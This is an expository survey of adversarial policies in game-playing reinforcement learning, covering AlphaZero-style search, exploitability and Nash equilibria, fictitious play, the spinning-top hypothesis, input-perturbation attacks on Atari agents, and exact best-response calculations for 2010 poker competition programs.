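# Adversarial policies in multi-agent reinforcement learning before the Go attacks

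## Self-play agents and the idea of an adversarial opponent

An adversarial policy is an opponent trained solely to beat one particular game-playing agent. It often wins through behaviour that no competent player would show, and it can lose to players its target beats easily. In late 2022 a research team used such opponents to defeat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human professional. Over the previous decade or so, studies of poker programs, simulated robots and board-game agents had already found agents that did well against ordinary opponents but badly against one built to beat them.

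### How a game-playing agent learns

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning. An agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward (after every step, or only at the end, as in a board game) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Nobody tells the agent which action was right. Training produces a policy, a rule by which the agent chooses its action from what it observes. A policy may be deterministic, always giving the same action in the same situation, or stochastic, giving each action a probability from which the agent draws at random. In deep reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output.

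An image classifier learns from a fixed set of examples. A reinforcement learner gathers its examples during training, as Huang, Papernot and colleagues point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), so its behaviour affects which situations it meets. It gets plenty of practice in the situations its behaviour leads to and little or none in others.

In a two-player game, the situations an agent faces also depend on its opponent, and the agent needs an opponent for millions of games. In self-play, the agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so the opponent improves at about the same pace as the agent, and training requires no human games. The drawback is that every opponent in training resembles the agent.

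Earlier game programs had a simpler design, in which a search function looks ahead through possible continuations and an evaluation function scores the positions. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, traces this design to the earliest days of computer chess. For decades the search was minimax, which tries every move, since a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte-Carlo tree search, which appeared in 2006, samples moves and deliberately leaves some out. It worked much better in Go. DeepMind combined it with deep neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. Because AlphaGo's search leaves out some moves, it may still miss a deep attack that starts with a harmless-looking one.

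### How an AlphaZero-style agent chooses a move

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone. AlphaZero is built around a neural network $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$ with weights $\theta$. The network takes a board position $s$ and outputs a probability for each move, $\mathbf{p}$, and an estimate of how the game will end, $v$. People call these two outputs, or heads, the policy network and the value network, although they belong to one network.

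The network could play by itself, by taking the move with the highest probability. Normally it guides a search. Each simulation in the search starts at the current position and walks down a tree of continuations. From a position $x$ where the program is to move, the walk goes to the child $c$ (the position after one legal move) with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c \mid x)\,\frac{\sqrt{S(x)-1}}{1+S(c)}.$$

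*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) gives this formulation, lightly simplified here, for the whole family of programs. $\bar V(c)$ is the average of the network's value estimates over everything the search has examined from $c$ onward. The rest is an exploration bonus, in which $\hat\pi(c \mid x)$ is the network's probability for the move, $S$ counts how often the search has visited a position, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of exploration. On the opponent's turns, the program subtracts the bonus and picks the move with the lowest result. When the walk reaches a position outside the tree, the program adds that position, evaluates it once with the network, updates the averages along the path and starts again from the top of the tree. After the last simulation, it plays the move with the most visits.

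So the network's probabilities largely determine which moves the search explores. In a position with 800 visits and $\alpha$ set to 1, an untried move with a probability of 40% gets a bonus of about 11, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets about 0.03, on a scale where a certain win is worth 1. The search will hardly explore the improbable move unless the alternatives turn out badly. The same holds for the opponent's replies, because the program uses its own network to predict them. Those predictions are reasonable in self-play, where the opponent runs the same network, but may be poor against an unfamiliar opponent.

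Silver and colleagues argued that Monte-Carlo tree search should tolerate errors in the network's evaluations. Minimax carries the largest evaluation error in a subtree up to the root, whereas Monte-Carlo tree search averages the errors, which then tend to cancel. This is plausible when the errors point in different directions, but if the network misjudges every position in the subtree in the same way, averaging reduces the noise without removing the shared error.

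The search budget is the number of simulations per move, which papers also count in visits. AlphaZero used 800 simulations per move during training. In match games it had a minute per move, and in chess it examined about 80,000 positions a second, or nearly five million per move. The same network can therefore play at very different strengths depending on its budget, so a report that an opponent beat "AlphaZero" or "KataGo" means little unless it gives the budget.

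Training closes the loop. The program plays both sides of a game, with a search at every move. Afterwards it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the distribution over moves that the search produced. The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the result. The middle term pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's choices, so that the next search starts from a better guess. The last term keeps the weights small. AlphaZero went through 44 million such games in chess and 21 million in Go. Some random noise in the move probabilities at the root made it try moves that it would otherwise have skipped, but the player on the other side of the board was always AlphaZero. Nothing in the loss refers to any other kind of opponent.

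### Why a fixed victim makes the game a one-player problem

The standard model of several agents acting in one changing world is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which goes back to Shapley (1953), in *Stochastic Games*. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, used it to define the attack. Their two players are an adversary, with subscript $\alpha$, and a victim, with subscript $\nu$, and the game is

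$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)).$$

$S$ is now the set of possible states of the game, and $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the sets of actions available to each player. The transition function $T$ takes a state and both players' actions and returns a probability distribution over next states. The reward functions $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ give each player a reward based on the state, the two actions and the next state. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Go fits the model if the player whose turn it is not can only wait.

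With two learners this is a hard problem, because whatever either one learns changes what is best for the other. Now hold the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ fixed. In any state $s$ its action is a random draw $a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$, and the odds of that draw never change. One can therefore put the draw inside the rules of the game:

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s').$$

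Written out as a probability, the new transition function averages over everything the victim might do:

$$T_\alpha(s' \mid s, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_\nu(a_\nu \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu).$$

The victim's action no longer appears on the left-hand side, so $M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha)$ is a Markov decision process, the ordinary single-agent setting of reinforcement learning. The attacker looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t R'_\alpha$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ gives later rewards less weight.

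Rock-paper-scissors shows this on a small scale. Suppose the victim plays rock half the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Against it, paper earns $0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$ points a round on average, rock loses 0.1 and scissors loses 0.2. Because the victim's probabilities are fixed and known, the adversary only has to pick the move with the highest average score, so it should play paper every time. This is a poor strategy against other opponents, since anyone who notices it can win every round with scissors.

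In *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Littman (1994) described a shortcoming of single-agent models, which can only treat other agents as part of the environment, with fixed behaviour. An attacker can use such a model when the victim's policy is fixed, because the game then reduces to a one-player problem. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) make this reduction in *Approximate Exploitability* and note that the optimal policy in the one-player problem is the best response to the victim, which game theorists use to compute a strategy's exploitability.

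The reduction still holds if the victim uses search, since a network and a search budget together make a fixed rule. If the victim carries memory from one step to the next, that memory has to count as part of the state. The attacker usually does not know $T_\alpha$, even when the rules of the game are public, because $T_\alpha$ depends on $\pi_\nu$, so the attacker has to learn by playing. Learning yields at most an approximate best response. A winning adversary therefore shows that the victim has a real weakness, but failing to find one does not show that the victim is sound, because the training may have been too short.

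### Altering the input and acting in the game

Earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents had no opponent in them at all. They borrowed the adversarial example from image recognition, a picture with changes too small to notice that make a classifier give a wrong label. Huang and colleagues tried this on agents for four Atari video games, Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, which they had trained with three different algorithms. The attacker intercepts each screen image $x$ on its way to the policy and adds

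$$\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $J$ is a loss that grows as the network moves away from its preferred action. For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction of change that raises this loss, and the attacker shifts the pixel by $\epsilon$ in that direction. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. One brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so rounding the picture to 8 bits would erase the change.

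Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, did similar work on Pong alone and found that calculated changes to the frames did damage at far lower levels than random noise. Altering every tenth frame, about 125 times per game, had little effect, but altering about 120 frames chosen because the agent's value estimate showed it was close to scoring did much more harm.

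These attacks show that the networks are brittle, but they give the attacker the unusual power to edit a network's input directly. Gleave and colleagues observe that a pedestrian or another driver can affect a self-driving car's camera image only in physically realistic ways, and cannot add noise to chosen pixels or make a building disappear. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's data feed, but cannot rewrite other people's orders. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since Huang and colleagues suggest that paint on a road might have the same effect as altered pixels, but most input attacks clearly rely on direct edits.

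In 2022 Lan and colleagues got KataGo, with a search budget below 50 visits, to play badly by adding two well-chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues object that the move history then implies that KataGo itself had just chosen a poor move. An attacker who can dictate the opponent's moves also has easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

An adversarial policy makes legal moves in the shared game and does not alter what the victim observes, so the victim sees the game's true state. The adversary wins by steering play into states where the victim's policy chooses badly. Those states may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything the victim met in training. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) credits Gleave and colleagues with introducing the idea. They in turn cite Behzadan and Munir, who in 2019 pitted autonomous vehicles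 against an adversarial car. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a partly cooperative activity like driving, so a successful attack there need not reveal a mistake.

Researchers have also continued to study attacks that alter agents' inputs. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies small perturbations to the observations of cooperating agents, and reports effective attacks even when the attacker lacks the data needed to train an imitation of the victims.

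### What the attacker may know

Gleave and colleagues give the attacker black-box access, so it can play against the victim as often as it likes and see its actions, but not its weights or internal activations. Wang and colleagues give the attacker gray-box access, so it can also run the victim's network on any position and read the output, but it still cannot see the weights. This access helps an adversary that searches, because it can use the victim's network in its search tree to predict the victim's replies. Huang and colleagues use "black-box" differently. Their attacker has access to the training environment and sometimes knows the network's design. It trains a substitute agent and relies on the fact that changes that fool the substitute often fool the target too.

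Anyone who can run a copy of a commercial or open-source Go program has gray-box access to it. If the program is open source, an attacker could also read the weights, so a test that forbids this is harder for the attacker than a real attack would be.

The remaining assumption is that the victim is frozen. Developers commonly train a model and then deploy it with static weights. Gleave and colleagues note that in safety-critical systems, standard practice is to validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Freezing also lets an attacker train against a victim that does not adapt. Human players already benefit from this on online Go servers, and Wang and colleagues remark that people there can play the same bot repeatedly and adjust their strategy while the bot stays the same. The assumption fits less well where a developer keeps updating the system or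 limits how many games an outsider can play.

Nobody can compute optimal play in Go, so every Go program has weaknesses, and anyone with enough computing power could beat KataGo by training a stronger version of it. Because a win alone therefore doesn't establish an attack, Wang and colleagues consider how much computing power the adversary uses in training and play, along with its win rate. They also look for non-transitivity, a cycle in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary.

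The main works appeared between 2011 and 2022. Johanson and colleagues published work on exact worst-case calculations for poker in 2011. The Atari papers appeared in February and May 2017, Lisý and Bowling published a search-based poker measure that same year, and AlphaZero followed in December. Gleave and colleagues released their robot experiments in May 2019, and Timbers and colleagues released their learned best responses in April 2020. Wu and colleagues published further work on simulated robots in 2021, and Wang and colleagues posted the attack on KataGo in November 2022.

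## What game theory says about self-play and worst-case opponents

Game theory has exact terms for the worst that can happen to an agent. Take a zero-sum game in which two players use policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and write $v_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ for player $i$'s average score. The policies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can score more by changing only their own:

$$v_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \ge v_i(\pi'_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{for each player } i \text{ and every alternative } \pi'_i.$$

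The subscript $-i$ stands for the other player. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every finite game of this kind has an equilibrium, possibly one in which the players choose at random. By the same theorem, player 1 has a policy that secures a certain average score against any opponent, and player 2 has a policy that keeps player 1 from averaging more. That score is the game value:

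$$v_1^* = \max_{\pi_1}\Bigl[\,\min_{\pi_2} v_1(\pi_1,\pi_2)\Bigr].$$

Player 2 can secure $v_2^* = -v_1^*$.

A best response to $\pi_i$ is an opponent that holds player $i$ to the lowest possible score, $b(\pi_i) = \arg\min_{\pi_{-i}} v_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$. Player $i$'s shortfall is the gap between the game value and that lowest score:

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) = v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, b(\pi_i)).$$

Timbers and colleagues add up the shortfalls of both players to get NashConv, and divide by the number of players to get exploitability:

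$$\text{NashConv}(\pi) = \delta_1(\pi_1) + \delta_2(\pi_2), \qquad \text{exploitability}(\pi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{NashConv}(\pi).$$

Both are zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. Papers define "exploitability" differently. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) uses it for the undivided sum, known as the duality gap in work on matrix games, so figures from two papers can differ by a factor of two.

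Consider a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss. The opponent's options earn, on average:

- paper: $0.50 - 0.25 = 0.25$
- rock: $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$
- scissors: $0.25 - 0.50 = -0.25$

The best response is to play paper every time. The game value is 0, because a player who picks each action a third of the time breaks even against anyone, so the lopsided player's shortfall is $0 - (-0.25) = 0.25$. If both players use the lopsided mix, NashConv is 0.5 and exploitability is 0.25. If the opponent switches to the even mix, NashConv drops to 0.25 and exploitability to 0.125, although the first player has not improved. The shortfall $\delta$ is clearer for a single agent, so "exploitability" below means $\delta$ unless the figure belongs to a pair of players. The lopsided player breaks even against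 the even mix, so a match between them would not reveal the weakness.

### What a winning adversary proves

Any adversary $\alpha$ does at most as well as the best response. The victim's score against $\alpha$ is therefore at least its score against $b(\pi_i)$, and

$$\delta_i(\pi_i) \ge v_i^* - v_i(\pi_i, \alpha).$$

An adversary's average score minus the value of the game is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability, so estimating the bound takes only that value and a series of games. Nobody knows the value of Go or chess for either colour, but if the players take each colour equally often, the value is exactly half the points. If an adversary scores 80% under those conditions, the victim's exploitability is at least 0.3 on a scale where a win is worth 1, apart from sampling error.

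The bound can be loose. Against the lopsided rock-paper-scissors player, an adversary that plays paper 60% of the time and rock 40% earns 0.15 a round, well below the player's true exploitability of 0.25. In one of Timbers and colleagues' poker tests, a learned adversary found only 69% of the known exploitability of a player that always calls.

Now suppose the adversary's training goes wrong and it always plays scissors. It loses 0.25 a round, so the inequality gives $\delta \ge -0.25$. This bound is uninformative because exploitability can never be negative. A failed attack always gives an uninformative bound. Proving a victim safe would require an upper bound on what any opponent could earn, which requires a complete calculation over the game.

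### Why exploitability says little about chess agents

Chess has no hidden information and no chance, so some deterministic policy plays it perfectly, but nobody can compute that policy. Any actual chess program presumably loses to some line of play, and if the program is deterministic, an opponent who knows the line can repeat it in every game. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong agent that has one such losing line with an agent that always resigns. A best response to either agent wins every game, so both have the highest possible exploitability, although the strong agent may be able to beat every human player.

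Rock-paper-scissors does not have this problem, because randomised play allows exploitability to fall between zero and one. Some researchers get intermediate values in board games too, by having the agents sample their moves and starting games from random openings, so that a single memorised line no longer wins every time.

Timbers and colleagues propose measuring how hard the exploit is to find, for example by the amount of training the adversary needs. This separates the two chess agents, since beating the one that resigns takes no training. But the measure also depends on the attacker. An adversary with a better learning algorithm or access to the victim's network may find the same weakness with a fraction of the training. The training used in a successful attack is therefore an upper bound on the amount needed to exploit the agent, and later attacks may lower it.

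### When self-play converges

George Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951 as a method for computing an equilibrium. In every round, each player chooses the best response to everything the opponent has played so far. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies approach the set of equilibria (Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono, *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, 2026).

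One can follow the process by hand in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose both players open with rock and stick with their current action when actions are tied. They then play paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, paper 12 times, and so on in ever longer runs. After those 31 rounds, each player has chosen rock 10 times, paper 15 times and scissors 6 times. The best response to that record is scissors, which earns $(15-10)/31$, or about 0.16 a round. After 100 runs, which take nearly 15,000 rounds, the best response to the record earns less than 0.007 a round. Each player's average play becomes almost unexploitable, but a rival could always beat the action the player is currently using.

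A developer who trains a neural network by self-play normally keeps the last network rather than an average of them all. In the single-author preprint *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) compared the two on rock-paper-scissors. After 5,000 steps of simple self-play, in which each player repeatedly adjusts its strategy to do better against the other's current one, NashConv was 1.999 out of a possible 2. Fictitious play had reduced it to 0.025, close to the 0.023 expected from the run lengths above.

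Convergence can also take impractically long. In rock-paper-scissors the gap to equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/2}$ after $t$ rounds, and in 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that it shrinks at least this fast in every zero-sum game. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, built a game with ten actions per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy and colleagues then constructed, for every whole number $k \ge 2$, a game with $(k+1)^2 - 5$ actions in which it shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. With 76 actions, reducing the gap tenfold takes 100 million times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many in rock-paper-scissors. These games are artificial, and nobody has shown that a familiar board game converges this slowly, but Robinson's guarantee puts no useful limit on the time needed. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point*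 (2026) adds that in some games the averages never settle on a single equilibrium, which is harmless here because the gap still goes to zero.

Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver extended fictitious play to games with many successive moves in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (2015). In the form used with learning agents, each new agent trains towards an approximate best response to a uniform mixture of all earlier agents. Because old opponents stay in the mixture, the agent cannot simply forget how to beat them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes the drawback that the agent spends many games on opponents far too weak to teach it anything.

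AlphaZero's self-play has no such mixture, but a separate argument applies to games like Go. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, states that self-play provably converges to an equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, where both players see everything. *DiffFP* (2025) gives the condition that the learner must find a best response at every iteration. If the learner found the best reply in every position, including those that neither copy ever reaches, one iteration would correct the last moves of the game, the next would correct the moves before them, and correct play would spread back to the empty board. A Go program learns only from the positions that come up in its own games, so the argument fails wherever the program generalises badly to other positions.

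### Cycles and stalls in practice

In a transitive game, if agent A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, observe that self-play relies on transitivity. It trains each agent to beat its predecessor, which is general progress only if the new agent also beats all the earlier ones.

Balduzzi and colleagues write $\phi(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w})$ for the result when agent $\mathbf{v}$ plays agent $\mathbf{w}$, which is positive when $\mathbf{v}$ wins. In the purest transitive case, each agent $\mathbf{v}$ has a rating $f(\mathbf{v})$, and $\phi(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w}) = f(\mathbf{v}) - f(\mathbf{w})$. In a purely cyclic game, every agent's wins and losses cancel out over the whole set of agents. They prove that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. An Elo rating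 gives each agent a single number, so it can capture only the transitive part.

Their "disc game" is a purely cyclic example. An agent is a point in a disc, and

$$\phi(\mathbf{v}, \mathbf{w}) = v_1 w_2 - v_2 w_1.$$

Suppose the disc has radius 1 and self-play starts at $(1,0)$. The best response is $(0,-1)$, followed by $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$, and then $(1,0)$ again, so training returns to its starting point after four updates. Each new agent beats its predecessor by one point, the largest possible margin, yet the fourth agent, $(0,1)$, loses to the first. Training never reaches the equilibrium, which is the agent at $(0,0)$ that draws with everyone.

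One difficulty is that best responses can change abruptly. In rock-paper-scissors, the best response to someone who plays rock slightly too often is paper, but if they shift a little towards paper, it becomes scissors. Martin and Sandholm describe the same problem in a game where player 1 chooses a number $x$, player 2 chooses $y$, and player 1 receives $xy$. If both players follow their gradients, they circle the equilibrium forever, because player 2 has to relearn its reply each time $x$ changes sign.

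Balduzzi and colleagues tested self-play on two highly non-transitive games about dividing up resources. The final agent from self-play did worse than the output of three methods that build up a population of agents. In one of the games, Colonel Blotto, the full set of agents produced during self-play slightly outperformed two of those three methods, so earlier agents had some of the strengths that the final one lacked. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn against judging a game only from the agents available, since someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that rock was simply the weaker choice.

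Self-play can also stop improving before it reaches an equilibrium. It is then usually said to be at a local equilibrium, where no small change to either player's network helps, though a large change would. *DiffFP* reports that progress can stall even in transitive games, because of local minima or because the network cannot express a better policy. Savcı found a stall in matrix games while testing a method that pulls each new strategy towards the average of the earlier ones. When the pull was too strong, the strategy and the average converged and stopped changing at an exploitability of about 0.1.

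Savcı also trained agents without search on board games, froze them, and trained a new opponent against each. After ordinary self-play, the new opponent won 79% of games in Connect Four and 94% in Othello, but only 25% in Animal Shogi, a small relative of Japanese chess. The convergence proof did not help much at this scale (1,000 training updates for the agent and 400 for its opponent), even though all three are perfect-information games. Training against a mixture of past agents did not help much either, and the new opponent still won 86% of games in both Connect Four and Othello. The 25% in Animal Shogi gives no lower bound on exploitability, because it is below half.

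Savcı blames cycling for the poor results in Connect Four and Othello. The direct evidence is that exploitability hardly fell during training. But a learner that was merely too weak would show the same flat curve, and Savcı concludes that this happened in Hex. The same kind of learner did much better, however, when training pulled it towards a running average of its earlier policies. The new opponent's win rate fell to 43% in Connect Four and 55% in Othello, so weakness alone cannot account for the difference.

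### The spinning-top hypothesis

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that cycles don't run through every level of play. If they did, the success of self-play in Go and chess would be hard to understand. The paper pictures a game as a spinning top, where height stands for general strength and width for the amount of non-transitivity at that strength. In this picture, games that people like to play are narrow at the bottom, very wide in the middle and narrow again at the top.

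"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" starts from what makes a game worth playing. Practice has to improve results, so the game needs a strong transitive part. It also needs different styles of play that counter one another, which give the game its width. The paper suggests that style matters less as players improve, until skill decides nearly everything. At the very bottom are strategies that try to lose, and few of those lose to everyone.

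To support the claim of a wide middle, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that long cycles of strategies exist. In their construction, each strategy has its own identification number. Two strategies begin a game by encoding their numbers in harmless moves, then look up who should win in a shared table and play accordingly. If either player can still win after each has sent $n$ bits, the table can assign any results to $2^n$ strategies, including results that form a single cycle. On a Go board, each player can place stones on their own half in any order and send about 1,000 bits before the outcome is fixed, so Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. These strategies are absurd, and nobody would play them. The proof doesn't show that long cycles become rare among strong players, and Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish their hypothesis.

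"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" reports experiments on eight small board games, including Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. In each game, about 1,000 agents played one another. The agents came from standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and some of them tried to lose. They were then sorted into clusters. The first cluster contains every agent that appears in an equilibrium of the whole table of results. Removing those agents and solving the remaining table gives the second cluster, and so on. A large cluster means that many agents are needed to cover one another's weaknesses. Clusters were largest at middling strength and shrank towards both ends. Blotto and a tiny version of poker did not show this shape.

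The ninth data set came from AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, whose training produced a league of 900 agents. It had a similar shape, but Czarnecki and colleagues caution that the data reflect how the agents were trained more than the game itself. Later agents had trained to beat the earliest ones, which could not adapt in return and so looked as if they were trying to lose.

The board-game evidence is real, but it applies less to strong Go programs than the spinning-top picture suggests. Some narrowing at the top is inevitable in these games, because an unbeatable player exists. (In most zero-sum games, no player is unbeatable without randomising. By a formula in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026), a randomly generated zero-sum game with ten actions per player has on average about 0.0001 equilibria in which neither player randomises.) In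 tic-tac-toe a nine-move search already plays perfectly, so the sample includes a perfect player. No program comes near perfect play on a full-size Go board, and the experiments cannot show how wide the spinning top still is at the level of the best programs.

Similarity is a rival explanation for orderly rankings among strong agents. According to *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (2024), populations of similar competitors are highly transitive in expectation. Successive versions of one self-play program are similar almost by construction, so their orderly ranking may come from that similarity. If so, an outside agent with a different style could still upset it.

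Recent measurements provide only indirect evidence about the hypothesis. In Savcı's Animal Shogi experiments, the agent trained by ordinary self-play was both the strongest in direct matches and the hardest to exploit, as one would expect if robustness came with skill. But the experiments compared training methods in one small game and did not track agents as they improved to expert strength.

Adversarial policies expose a larger gap, since they are often weak players overall. Czarnecki and colleagues first describe an idealised game in layers, where every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. That would rule out a weak specialist that beats a strong agent. They say real games are not so neat, and the clusters they measured obey a looser rule. Each cluster as a whole does at least as well as any later one when both sides choose their best mixture of agents, but a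 single agent can still beat one from an earlier cluster. For example, rock-paper-scissors could have a fourth option that beats rock and loses to both paper and scissors. An even mix of the original three beats this option two times out of three, so it forms the second cluster by itself, even though it always beats rock, which is in the first.

The sampling made it hard to find cases where a weak agent beats a strong one. None of the board-game agents had trained against a particular opponent, and the cluster sizes do not measure how often such upsets happen. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that a learning algorithm asked only to beat certain opponents may return a very weak strategy that happens to do so, and that non-transitivity may therefore be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people. An opponent of that sort, trained against KataGo, later tested the hypothesis at superhuman strength.

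## Measuring the worst case in poker

For large games, exploitability remained a theoretical quantity until poker researchers calculated it for programs entered in competitions. Poker suited this test because many developers were already trying to approximate a Nash equilibrium, so worst-case performance measured how close they had come.

In heads-up Texas hold'em, each of two players gets two private cards. Five more cards appear face up over four betting rounds, in which players can fold, call or raise. Before the deal, one player must bet a big blind and the other a small blind worth half as much, and they swap seats after every hand. Researchers measure winnings in thousandths of a big blind (mbb) per hand. Someone who folds every hand loses 1,000 mbb in one seat and 500 in the other, which averages 750. A professional aims to win at least 50 mbb per hand. Because the players alternate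 seats, the game value averages zero, and an agent's exploitability is the average amount a best response wins from it per hand.

### Exact best responses in limit hold'em

Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet, which leaves about $10^{14}$ decision points and $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ game states. The obvious way to compute a best response visits every state once. At the end of each possible hand, the computation weights the result by the probability that the victim would hold those cards and have bet that way. It then works back to the start, choosing the most profitable action at each of the attacker's decisions. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that this would take ten years at three billion states a second, and they cut the time to about a day.

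Most of the speedup came from organising the calculation around public information, meaning the bets and the face-up cards. In each public situation, a player could hold any of up to 1,326 hands. The new method keeps the victim's probabilities for all its hands together, so it doesn't have to look them up again for each hand the attacker might hold. Johanson and colleagues estimated that this alone made the calculation 110 times faster. Only the relative strength of the hands matters at the showdown, so they made that step 7.7 times faster by sorting the hands and moving down the list instead of comparing every pair, with a correction for cards that both players cannot hold at once. Treating suits as interchangeable wherever the rules allow shrank the game tree by a factor of 21.5. The remaining work was split into 24,570 independent pieces of about 4.5 minutes each, which would take 76 days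 on one processor or just over a day on 72.

The answer is exact apart from rounding, so no attacker could win more on average. Johanson and colleagues applied the method, with the developers' cooperation, to programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The competition had two events for this game, an instant run-off that repeatedly dropped the weakest program and a bankroll event that counted total winnings. The table lists Johanson and colleagues' figures, in mbb, beside the placings published by the Computer Poker Research Group (2010) at the University of Alberta.

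| Program | Top-three place | Result against Rockhopper | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | 3rd, run-off | −3 ± 2 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | 2nd, bankroll | −1 ± 4 | 141 |
| GGValuta | 2nd, run-off | −7 ± 2 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 1st, run-off | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | none | −37 ± 6 | 318 |
| PULPO | 1st, bankroll | −9 ± 2 | 399 |
| Littlerock | none | −77 ± 5 | 422 |

Rockhopper won the run-off but was more than twice as exploitable as the program in third place. PULPO won the bankroll event, although a best response could win 399 mbb a hand from it, over half of what a player would lose by folding every hand. Its design deliberately accepts higher exploitability in return for bigger wins against weak opponents. Four programs finished within 10 mbb of Rockhopper in direct play, and their exploitability ranged from 135 to 399 mbb a hand.

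*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) later called the relationship between match results and exploitability in limit hold'em indiscernible. That seems too strong for these seven programs. The six that lost to Rockhopper rank in nearly the same order by size of loss as by exploitability, though some of the gaps are within the margin of error. Match results carried some information about robustness, but Rockhopper was not the least exploitable program, and the results didn't show how large the weaknesses were.

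The most relevant case for later work on superhuman agents is Polaris, an Alberta program that defeated a team of professionals at limit hold'em in 2008. Johanson and colleagues measured its five component strategies and found exploitabilities between 227 and 264 mbb, about five times the margin a professional hopes for. These figures don't apply directly to Polaris as a whole because it switched strategies in response to its opponent, according to the Computer Poker Research Group's *The Second Man-Machine*. Still, the professionals lost to a program whose components each had a large weakness.

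A best response is also computed with full knowledge of the victim's strategy, which no human opponent had. Johanson and colleagues thought an adversary without this knowledge was unlikely to win even the 135 mbb available against the least exploitable program. Their calculation proves that a winning strategy exists, but not that an attacker could learn one by playing.

### Why the programs were exploitable

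Developers built most of these programs with counterfactual regret minimisation, a form of self-play in which a strategy shifts towards actions that would have done better. As in fictitious play, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. Limit hold'em was too large to solve directly at the time, so developers solved a smaller "abstract" game that grouped similar hands together and used its solution in the real game. The program therefore had to play every hand in a group the same way.

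Earlier work on toy games had found that grouping hands more finely could make the resulting strategy more exploitable. Johanson and colleagues found no sign of this in limit hold'em, where larger abstractions consistently lowered exploitability across four ways of grouping hands. Longer training was less reliable. In two abstractions of equal size, exploitability in the real game fell quickly and then rose slowly, while exploitability in the abstract game kept falling. They describe this as a form of overfitting to the abstract game.

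They also found that solving a game with slightly altered payoffs could make a strategy less exploitable. One Polaris component, trained with a 7% bonus on every win, was exploitable for 227 mbb, compared with 235 for the ordinary solution of the same abstraction. They tentatively suggested that the altered payoffs hide some of the errors that come from grouping hands.

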